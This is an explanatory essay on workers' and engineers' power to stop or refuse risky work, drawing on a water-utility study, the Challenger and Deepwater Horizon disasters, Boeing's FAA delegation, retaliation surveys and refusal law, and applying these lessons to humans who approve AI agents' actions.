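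Most of the evidence comes from six crews, ten operators in all, who repaired leaks, burst mains and sewer pipes. Some operators worked alone from a truck, and others worked in pairs with an excavator. Havinga rode in the passenger seat, watched the work and asked questions between jobs. The researchers counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew at least considered not finishing a job at the assigned time with its usual members.

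Stopping was routine by that definition. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, in several cases after only looking at the site. More than half the days Havinga observed included at least one stop. The crew would call the scheduling office, say what the job needed, and leave it for another crew.

Operators stopped work mostly for practical reasons. A job might be easier with a bigger crew or with tools the crew lacked, or it might run past the end of the shift. Some repairs would have cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Operators also mentioned fatigue and noisy work at night, but Havinga did not see them stop for either reason. Many of these decisions made the work safer, but the operators thought of them as finding the best way to do the job.

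Workers rarely stopped because of a procedure. Before hazardous work, a crew had to confirm on a tablet that each required precaution was in place. All but one of the crews said that at least one checklist they had filled in that day had items they could not meet. Some ticked those items anyway, and others left them blank or marked them with a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. They saw no point in stopping, because the next crew would have the same tools and face the same conditions.

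In the daily vehicle inspections, too, crews went through the list but gave less attention to the slow or difficult items. One operator said a thorough inspection of a truck, trailer and excavator could take two hours. Crews expected comments from supervisors and the scheduling office if they lost that much working time, and they lacked the skill to judge some parts properly.

Havinga saw only one checklist requirement lead to a stop. An operator found that his job was inside a rail corridor and phoned to say he needed a rail observer. He knew the requirement without opening the checklist. Unlike the impossible items, this one could be met with some planning, which would make the next crew safer.

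Crews could also be reluctant to stop. They felt more pressure to continue if a customer's water was already off, and they disliked leaving an open hole that could endanger the public. At the most remote depot, operators were more likely to hear what happened to the jobs they gave up, and they talked more about the burden on colleagues. If a job was urgent and no other crew was available, they carried on.

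### Does another way to do the job matter more than courage?

The utility's crews stopped when someone else could do the job better and otherwise continued. This suggests that refusal may depend less on bravery or a written policy than on having another way to get the job done. Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations should give workers alternatives they can arrange themselves. In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, Havinga gives Provan the example of a dedicated asbestos team. Workers who find asbestos would know that the company expects them to hand the job to that team.

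The engineer's calculation shows why this could work. Suppose she could pass the change to a database team that tests backups every evening, and that doing so would hurt her only a tenth as much as refusing outright. Her threshold would fall from 25% to 2.5%. If the handover also cut the cost of delay from $20,000 to $5,000, the company's threshold would fall from 1% to 0.25%, so it should want her to refuse more often too. A promise not to punish her, by contrast, would leave the company with the full $20,000 cost of the delay.

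Having an alternative also makes it easier to refuse without accusing anybody. A manager has less reason to take "This needs the team with the test server" personally than "I think this is dangerous", because the first is about equipment. Having an alternative also addresses the belief that objecting makes no difference, because the engineer knows who will do the missing test.

But the study can't show that alternatives matter more than courage or fear. The operators also said that people took their concerns seriously and that colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue had not been punished. They did not have to justify handing a job over. The utility had all of these advantages at once, so nobody can tell how often crews would have stopped if they could call another crew but had a hostile boss.

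The study also defines stopping broadly enough to include leaving a repair for the next shift, which involves no conflict with anyone. It therefore shows that many stops are easy, but provides much less evidence about workers who have to halt a job that a manager wants finished. In the podcast, Havinga says that some stop decisions are difficult, and that organising work differently could prevent many of these. He also thinks that stopping was easier at the utility because operators, supervisors and schedulers shared the planning. An operator who received jobs directly from one supervisor would have faced more tension with that person.

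Fear keeps some workers from stopping work. In the CSB's investigation of a 1999 fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in California, workers said that the economic consequences and production pressure discouraged them from stopping work, and they were very worried about retaliation. After a fatal explosion in 2012 on a Black Elk platform in the Gulf of Mexico, the offshore regulator reported that contractors had not stopped the job because they feared being fired. Shutting down a refinery or platform costs far more than leaving a water company's leaking meter until the next day, and there may be no second crew to call.

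Giving a refused job to someone else helps only if something about the job changes. The next crew at the utility brought equipment, people or time that the first crew lacked, but nothing about a database deletion changes when a third colleague approves it.

### When the authority becomes grounds for blame

The US offshore rule gives workers both the authority and the responsibility to stop work. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) warned that workers may therefore face criticism if they stop a job and blame if they let it continue. The rule protects them from reprisals if they stop work, but not if they fail to stop work that, in hindsight, they should have stopped. A worker who did not understand the hazard could still be blamed after an accident.

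Employers sometimes strengthen this obligation by asking workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues note that such policies can be used to hold workers accountable after an accident. Bertolet supports stop-work authority but warns that it can shift responsibility to the wrong people, since employers shouldn't offer unsafe work in the first place.

CSB feared that the threat of blame would teach workers to avoid noticing hazards rather than make them more careful. A worker who never noticed a hazard has a better excuse than one who noticed it and said nothing. In the database example, the engineer has the same reason to read only the summary.

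British and Norwegian rules are meant to avoid this. Under the British regulations, the powers of offshore safety representatives impose no duty on them, and a Norwegian representative who halts work is not liable for the employer's losses. This solution is hard to apply to approvers because checking the action is their job, whereas a safety representative can have a power without a duty because other people remain responsible for the work.

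### The Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that Transocean owned and BP used to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, its crew was finishing work on the well when oil and gas began to flow into it. *Safety Alert for the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), a US government notice, describes this flow as undetected. The flow became a blowout, and two explosions followed. Eleven people died, 115 survived, and the rig sank two days later.

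BP and Transocean already had stop-work programmes when the disaster happened, but CSB describes them as lacking adequate protection for workers. The US government responded to the disaster partly by requiring programmes that, CSB points out, are of the same type.

BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), from the offshore regulator at the time, named the crew's failure to stop work after "multiple hazards and warnings" as a contributing cause, in a passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource. The regulator's panel concluded that the central cause was the failure of a cement barrier in the well, according to the Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) reports that the panel put most of the blame on BP.

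This finding doesn't explain why the crew carried on. They may have misread the warnings, in which case a promise of no reprisals would not have helped, because they had no objection to raise. Or they may have understood the danger but been afraid to speak, and better protection might have saved the rig. The safety alert describes the final flow of oil and gas as "undetected", which fits the first explanation, but someone could still have kept quiet about an earlier warning.

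The finding also shows how investigators can fault workers for not using their authority to stop work. A panel can reasonably say that stopping would have prevented the explosion, but the crew were in the most danger, so they had the strongest reason to stop if they understood what was happening.

### What carries over to AI approvals

AI errors are usually harder to see than the hazards at the water utility. An operator there can see that he is about to dig beside a railway line, but an AI agent's summary of a bad change may look much like its summary of a good one. The engineer is therefore more like a rig crew judging a well from instrument readings.

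The harm from an AI-driven action also tends to fall on someone other than the approver. A rig worker who lets a dangerous job continue may die, while the engineer risks only her pay. The Black Elk contractors were on the platform themselves and still kept working for fear of losing their jobs. They may not have realised how great the danger was, but their case gives reason to doubt that an approver will readily risk her job to protect strangers.

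Concern for strangers can still be a strong motive. The water crews postponed some jobs so that families would have water at dinner time, but the same concern made them keep working once the water was off. If a hospital patient is waiting for treatment or customers can't use a website, an approver may feel that approving quickly is considerate.

The engineer can delay the change just by asking for a test. That gives her an advantage over workers who must interrupt a job in progress, such as Hart, the nurse who interrupted a sepsis protocol.

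The lesson about alternatives should apply to approvers if the next person can do something the approver could not, such as test the backup or examine the patient. If a second reviewer gets the same summary and deadline, the approver has little reason to stop, like the water crews with their impossible checklist items.

Letting people hand over work without an explanation is also riskier with AI. A repair crew's reason for leaving one leaking pipe may not matter to anyone else, but a flaw in an AI agent may affect its next hundred changes. The company needs to know why the engineer refused, yet asking her to explain makes refusing harder. A brief note of what the next person should check, like the information the water crews gave the scheduling office, may be a workable compromise.

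Somebody must also have time to handle the proposals that reviewers refer to them. The lender's reviewer in the earlier illustration checked about three hundred proposals a day. If she referred a tenth of them to a specialist and each took fifteen minutes, that would be seven and a half hours of work a day, so the lender would need roughly one specialist for every reviewer.

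## What happens when engineers are pressed to sign off?

An engineer whose sign-off is required can refuse without interrupting a job, but others can still press her to change her answer. In two well-documented cases, the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger and the approval of Boeing aircraft, people seeking approval were initially refused, and how they responded mattered more than the rule requiring sign-off.

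### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, which used rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters. Before each flight, Thiokol had to certify in writing that its hardware was ready. On 9 January 1986, Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's booster programme manager, signed the certification for Challenger's final flight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* records how Thiokol's engineers reopened the question of readiness on 27 January.

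Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the first of the two rings in a joint. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, gathered the engineers and called Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald told him that this had to be an engineering decision, not a programme management decision.

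A teleconference between Thiokol and NASA began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber would take longer to close the gap, and compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so cold was not obviously to blame. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold launch had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

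When Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked Kilminster for his view, Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled ("somewhat appalled," by his own account) by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the company's objection. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning and, according to McDonald and others, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy conceded that he might have used some of those words, but said he was objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

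Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. McDonald testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied.

The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in Utah, began by saying that they needed a management decision. The engineer Arnold Thompson went to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled the engineers and that none of them had spoken in favour of launching.

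The managers had technical arguments. In tests, O-rings had sealed even with far more rubber missing than any flight had worn away, and the managers expected the second ring to hold if the first one leaked. NASA had two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. Mason remembered a calm discussion and said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

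At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told them to fly outside the motor's qualified range. They replied that it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice. McDonald later said that he had refused to sign the recommendation, although Mulloy testified that he knew of no request that McDonald sign it. Kilminster signed it and faxed it at 11:45 p.m. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

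### A refusal that its owner took back

Thiokol's refusal had force while it lasted. Hardy would not launch against it, and early that evening Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had told Reinartz that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Lund had formed and voiced an objection, so his refusal passed the first two tests of survival, but it failed the third because he withdrew it. In the database example, the manager could bypass the engineer by finding a third colleague, whereas NASA didn't need another contractor because Thiokol changed its answer.

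Boisjoly repeatedly objected in front of his superiors, but he had no right of refusal because approval did not require his signature. He told the Commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he had done all he could.

Reinartz's question at the end was the engineers' last chance to tell NASA that they still disagreed, but by then speaking up would have meant contradicting their own company in front of its customer. The line was muted during the private discussion, so NASA heard only Thiokol's recommendation and could not tell that the engineers opposed it. People in an information cascade are in a similar position, because they see what others decided but not what they privately believed.

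The people above them heard even less. Late that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered the matter resolved at his own level. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, though he said this with hindsight.

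### From proving it safe to proving it dangerous

Lund said he changed his mind because Marshall officials had changed what they wanted Thiokol to prove. Thiokol was used to showing sceptical officials that its hardware was ready to fly, but that evening they wanted evidence that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. He said he did not notice the reversal until days later. Boisjoly had noticed it during the meeting, and quoted a colleague as saying that they had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe.

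The shift matters most when little is known about the risk. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10%. If the rule is to launch only when the engineers can show that the risk is below 1%, the shuttle stays on the ground. If the rule is to launch unless they can show that it will fail, the shuttle flies, and it would fly even if the chance were 50%. Boisjoly had no figure for the risk, which would have been enough to delay the launch under the first rule but counted in favor of launching under the second.

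The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them, a majority, didn't. An approver who is told to prove that an action will cause harm often cannot do so, even when the action is far too risky.

The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited were weaker evidence than they sounded. A shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster per flight would still complete 24 in a row about 29% of the time. None of the 24 had O-rings colder than 53°F, so they provided even less evidence about a launch at 26°F.

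Still, it was reasonable for NASA to question the engineers. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* points out that Thiokol faxed over the same data it had used to support earlier launches, and that the leak at 75°F seemed to undermine the link between leaks and cold. Requiring strict proof of safety would also have grounded every shuttle, and Boisjoly had been willing to fly within the range of past experience. But the weakness of the case for a 53°F limit did not justify having no limit. McDonald told the Commission that he could see why NASA took issue with 53°F, but not why it would accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified.

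The same switch can happen to an approver without anybody intending it. If the manager asks the database engineer, "What's wrong with the change?", she has to find a fault in several hundred lines of code, whereas "How do we know the backup works?" requires somebody to run the test. An AI system's recommendation tends to lead to the first question because it arrives as a finished proposal with reasons, and the approver then has to explain why she disagrees.

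### Gradual acceptance or pressure from managers?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, adds that in the Commission's view managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

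The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that the managers had followed the rules as they understood them. Over several years, people at NASA and Thiokol had found damaged O-rings after flights, analysed them and judged the damage acceptable. Each safe return made the next such judgment easier. She called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 damaged O-rings were an ordinary finding, and the evidence the engineers presented the night before the launch fell short of their own profession's standards.

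Much of the Commission's own evidence fits her account. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It put a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 after one ring eroded, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. Marshall did not record O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly-tracking system. Hardy thought the teleconference was much like the discussions before many previous flights.

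Gradual acceptance explains well why NASA's managers found the objection weak, but pressure better explains Lund's reversal. He had gone through the engineers' data and recommended against launching, then changed his answer within about half an hour, after his boss asked him to think like a manager. Both explanations could easily be true, because people push harder against an objection they already consider weak.

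Vaughan's account makes it less likely that a right to refuse alone would have prevented the launch. A promise not to punish anyone doesn't change a standard of evidence that everybody accepts, and an approver who has passed a hundred small faults in an AI agent's work will struggle to explain why the next one is different. In the Commission's account, the pressure came from a customer, so refusing also put Thiokol at risk of losing that customer's goodwill. Protecting employees from their employer would not remove that risk.

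### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

McDonald alerted the Commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. According to the trade site GlobalSpec, Boisjoly said Thiokol's managers and lawyers had advised the engineers to answer the Commission's questions with only yes or no. Both men gave full testimony instead.

Thiokol then stripped McDonald of much of his job and kept Boisjoly away from NASA. After the Commission's chairman and members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joints. Boisjoly went on sick leave later in 1986, never returned, and became a lecturer on engineering ethics.

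The two men suffered after they testified, so their case is better evidence about whistleblowing than about refusing, even though it looks like a failure of the fourth test. Nobody can know how Thiokol and NASA would have treated Lund if he had held firm. If the shuttle had then flown safely on a warmer day, he would have delayed a launch over a risk he could not prove.

### Boeing employees who approve for the government

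The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve new aircraft designs and certify that each finished aircraft is airworthy. It lacks the staff to do all of this itself, as Stars and Stripes (2021) explained, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. This arrangement is called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing has held one since 2009, and about 1,400 of its employees belonged to its ODA unit in 2021.

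Boeing pays these unit members, but they act for the FAA when they decide whether a design or an aircraft meets the rules, and they must refuse approval if it does not. Government authority backs their refusals but not the database engineer's.

Boeing surveyed its unit members about pressure in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. More than 520 people took part in the survey. Of these, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and the confusion of serving as both company expert and government representative. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he emphasised that 97% understood how to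 report undue pressure and said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety.

In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million, partly over alleged pressure on unit members at Boeing's plant in South Carolina (FAA, 2020). The FAA alleged that managers pressed staff to inspect an aircraft that was not ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers*, 2020). It also alleged that after one unit manager filed a report of undue pressure, Boeing declined to interview that manager for a promotion, although the FAA considered the candidate highly qualified. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million over a wider set of violations that included undue pressure, BloombergQuint reported.

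### The 2020 ban on interference

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with a law that, among other things, prohibits interference with unit members (49 U.S.C. § 44742, 2020, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*). A supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft who interferes with a unit member's work now personally faces a civil penalty, which is unusual because the FAA's earlier penalties were against the company.

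The law defines two kinds of interference. One is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to improperly influence the unit member. The other is giving unit members additional duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee described one such conflict, in which a whistleblower had to both prepare engines for a test and conduct it on the FAA's behalf.

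The ban would not cover much of the pressure in the database example. A manager who has already agreed, and who calmly mentions what an hour's delay costs, has made no threat. The ban also applies only to supervisors, so other design engineers can apply any amount of pressure without breaking it. Bloomberg's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that a unit member told the FAA in a 2021 interview, after the law took effect, that pressure from design engineers "happens all the time".

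A unit member who experiences interference must report it to an office at Boeing, their own employer. That office investigates and sends its results to the FAA. The law still allows the FAA to take action against the company under its other powers.

Another unit member told the FAA in 2021 about having to explain a refusal to a manager in a meeting. The employee indicated that the company then looked for someone else in the unit who would approve, CBS News reported. If a colleague signed without new evidence, the objection failed the third test.

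Boeing said that it had reminded managers to respect the unit's independence. It also supported the FAA's plan to survey all 1,400 members anonymously.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The 2020 law also required an independent review by an expert panel. The panel's report, published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

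By then Boeing had reorganised the unit to give its members' ordinary managers less control over them. The panel thought this had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still influence a member's salary and the ranking that decides whom the company lays off first. Some engineers said they had hardly any contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor also took part in the yearly audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.

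Interviewees said that after a decision Boeing did not like, their leaders could start treating them differently, and they could be given new assignments they had not asked for. Some employees said they did not get an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. None of these accounts proves that a refusal caused the harm, and the database engineer would have the same difficulty proving the cause after her performance review.

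FAA managers could also overrule a refusal. Agency staff told the panel of cases in which managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the agency's own oversight team without consulting either. The FAA is entitled to overrule someone who acts on its behalf, but an approver who relies on its support has less reason to resist her employer if the agency may settle the matter without asking why she refused.

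The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, it announced in September 2024.

### A 737 MAX and a delivery date

On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the announcement was about hundreds of quality failures at two factories. The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

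Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had introduced the year before under FAA oversight (Michigan Public, 2025).

By the FAA's account, the unit member passed the first two tests, because the member had an objection and the other employee knew about it. In its announcement, the FAA did not say whether the member gave in, whether someone else signed, or how the member fared afterwards. It also did not identify the other employee as a supervisor, so the 2020 ban may not apply to that person. The proposed fines against Boeing may make the company more careful, but they would not restore a lost raise or assignment.

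### Did the law change anything measurable?

The available figures come from different questions and different groups of people:

| When | Who asked | What unit members reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure |
| 2019 | Boeing | 44% reported undue pressure |
| May to July 2021 | FAA | 11 of 32 voiced concerns |
| Boeing's next survey after 2019 | Boeing | 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change, 6% said it was worse |

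The two earlier surveys predate the ban. The FAA conducted its interviews a few months after the ban, but interviewed too few people to show an effect. Even if the agency had picked the 32 people at random, the true share with concerns could have been from about 20% to 52%, a range that includes both earlier results.

The figures in the last row come from AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. They suggest improvement, since far more engineers saw less interference than saw more. But the engineers were judging how things had changed, so their answers can't be compared directly with 39% or 44%. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that nearly 25% of employees in a survey commissioned by Boeing still expected retaliation for pointing out safety problems. In a November 2025 survey, answers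 to every repeated question were more positive than nine months earlier, according to Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026). That survey covered the whole workforce, so it is weak evidence about unit members.

Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the law, because in the same few years Boeing reorganised the unit, the FAA watched the company more closely, and everyone involved knew that the MAX crashes had killed 346 people. If the incident over the delivery date happened as the FAA alleges, the practice still occurred about three years after the ban.

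The expert panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its measures to protect unit members were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the measures' effect. It would have helped a great deal to know how often a second member signed what the first had refused, and whether members who refused received smaller raises than those who did not.

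## How often are people punished for refusing, and does employment law protect them?

Boeing is probably not the only employer with no figures on what happens to staff who refuse. The closest thing to a general rate of punishment comes from surveys of employees who reported misconduct at work.

### What employees say in surveys

The largest recent survey is the *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit. It covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 65% had seen at least one of 26 kinds of misconduct in the past year. Of those, 72% reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. The 46% includes anyone who perceived retaliation after at least one of their reports.

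The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) gives the same rate, 46%, from a different survey, of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. Of those under 35, 52% reported harm, compared with 33% of those aged 55 and over. In the British part of the survey the rate was only 29%, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees 'fear retaliation' as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. If a quarter of the 753 British respondents knew of misconduct, as in the whole survey, the 29% is based on about 120 people, and the true figure could be from about 21% to 37%. Even the top of that range is well below 46%, so the rate probably varies by country.

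The accounting firm EY asked a different question and got a much lower figure. In its *Global Integrity Report*, 16% of employees said they had suffered retaliation for making a report or had seen someone else suffer it, compared with four in ten board members. The survey covered 5,464 people in 53 countries and territories, Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

| Survey | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
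| ECI, 2022–23 | Perceived retaliation after some or every report | 46% of those who reported |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024 | Personal disadvantage or retaliation | 46% of those who raised concerns |
| The same, Britain only | The same | 29% of those who raised concerns |
| EY, 2023–24 | Suffered retaliation, or saw someone else suffer it | 16% of employees, 40% of board members |

It is hard to say whether retaliation is becoming more common. In US surveys by ECI and its predecessor, the rate rose from 15% to 22% in two years (IR Impact, *Where next for business ethics?*, 2012) and was later 44% (ECI, *Global Workplace Survey*, 2018). But ECI has since changed its questions and no longer compares its global rates with those from before 2020.

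### Who suffers, and how

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They did not produce a rate of retaliation, but they concluded that context was probably the best predictor of who suffers it. They also found that the factors associated with intending to blow the whistle are only weakly related to actually doing it. Hofling's research on nurses showed a similar gap between intention and action.

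Studies of public employees also suggest that context matters. In *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, which used data from military and civilian staff at a large US base, people who lacked support from others reported more retaliation. Women reported more than men, and men with little power reported more than other men. In Norwegian local government, three out of four workers report serious misconduct, according to research reviewed in *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025). One explanation the review cites is that Norwegian managers and staff are closer in status.

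Retaliation ranges from snubs by colleagues to dismissal. Employees in the surveys that IR Impact covered described harassment, pay cuts and fears for their jobs. Edirisinghe and colleagues found studies of dismissal, bullying and ostracism, and of the anxiety, depression and family distress that followed. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) describes the case of a US Army employee who alleged that the Army suspended him after he questioned its security procedures and told him to raise such concerns only through his chain of command. The Army cancelled the suspension in a settlement. Losing a promotion or an interesting project is a milder penalty for an approver, but it is harder to reverse in a settlement.

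Employees can also face pressure before they report. Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses* reports that 54% of people who had used a reporting channel at a large organisation told EY they had faced pressure not to.

### Why 46% is not the risk of refusing

All of these rates depend on what employees believe happened to them. An employee may mistake an ordinary bad rating for retaliation, or may never learn that a manager blocked a promotion. Academic research has the same problem. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 31 looked only at the whistleblower's side. Twenty had only American participants, and most research in the field collects data at a single point in time, although retaliation can unfold over months.

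The rates also leave out everyone who kept quiet. If those people correctly expected punishment, the people who spoke up had more tolerant managers. In ECI's survey, 28% of those who saw misconduct did not report it. If they had all reported it, the overall retaliation rate could have been anywhere from about 33%, if none of them faced retaliation, to about 61%, if all of them did.

The silent group is larger in other surveys, which widens that range further. Ethisphere, which sells compliance services, says in *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) that half of those who witness misconduct don't report it. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* uses Gallup data and puts the share at 60%.

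Refusing to approve an AI-driven action could be less risky than making the reports covered by these surveys, because many of those reports concern bullying or abuse of authority, and the bully may be the reporter's boss. It could also be riskier, because an approver can't stay anonymous.

Approvers may also refuse changes far more often than employees report misconduct. Suppose an engineer refuses fifty changes in a year and has a 46% chance of being punished for at least one of them. If each refusal carries the same risk, that risk is about 1.2%. She could reasonably worry about her next refusal even though most of them would go unpunished.

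### Refusing dangerous work in the United States

Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless a law or contract forbids it. The main exception for safety is section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which bars employers from punishing employees for using their rights under the Act. According to the National Law Review, employees who complain about a hazard are protected if they act in good faith and reasonably believe the workplace is unsafe, even if they turn out to be wrong.

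Refusing to do the work is harder to justify than complaining about it. The OSH Act contains no general right to refuse, but a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, protects a refusal under these conditions:

- the employee acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative;
- a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury;
- there is too little time to have the danger removed through the usual channels, such as an inspection;
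- where possible, the employee has already asked the employer to fix the problem, without success.

The Supreme Court upheld this regulation unanimously in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio had to step onto a mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later, a foreman told Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell to go out on the old screen. They had already complained to managers, and Deemer had spoken to the federal safety agency the day before. When they refused, Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

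The regulation protects employees who make reasonable mistakes, which matters to anyone who has to decide before knowing all the facts. But the justices noted that an employee who relies on it may still face dismissal if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable. The regulation also does not require employers to pay people for work they refuse to do, so an employee can lose a shift's wages even when the refusal is lawful.

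Officials have sometimes read "imminent" danger very narrowly. In *Hazard or Hardship* (2013), the labour scholar Jeffrey Hilgert describes the first complaint under the OSH Act. In 1971, workers at an Allied Chemical plant in West Virginia complained that mercury was seeping through the cracked floors. A survey at the time of the inspection found signs of mercury poisoning in 67% of workers. The Labor Department nevertheless ruled that health hazards did not count as imminent dangers, and it fined the company $1,000. The ruling concerned the government's duty to act rather than a worker's right to refuse, but a worker who walked out over the mercury would have met the same objection.

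### A stronger right in Ontario

The Canadian province of Ontario gives workers more protection than the US regulation and, unlike it, sets out what must happen after a refusal. Workers may refuse if they have reason to believe that equipment or the condition of the workplace is likely to endanger them or a colleague. The danger need not be imminent or deadly. The employer must then investigate at once, with a worker representative present. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to refuse, a government inspector comes and decides.

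While the inspector's decision is pending, the employer can't give the job to someone else without telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. Under a rule like Ontario's, the database engineer's manager would have to tell a third colleague that the engineer had refused, and why. That would make it harder for the manager to keep asking people until someone approved. It would also break an information cascade, because the next person would learn what the engineer saw.

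If an Ontario worker complains of a reprisal, the employer has to prove that its action was not one. But the right to refuse dangerous work has exceptions for hospital staff, who cannot refuse because of a danger that is a normal part of their job, or when refusing would directly endanger someone else.

### Refusal in practice

Hilgert's cases show that a written right to refuse can offer little protection in practice. Duane Carlson, a cement truck driver in Minnesota, refused to drive his truck until the company repaired it. A mechanic and the company's safety director had confirmed the fault. According to court documents, the owner told Carlson to "keep your mouth shut and do what you are told" and said Carlson would be the first to lose his job. The company did not call him back after a seasonal layoff. He sued in 2003, and the final ruling against him came in 2008.

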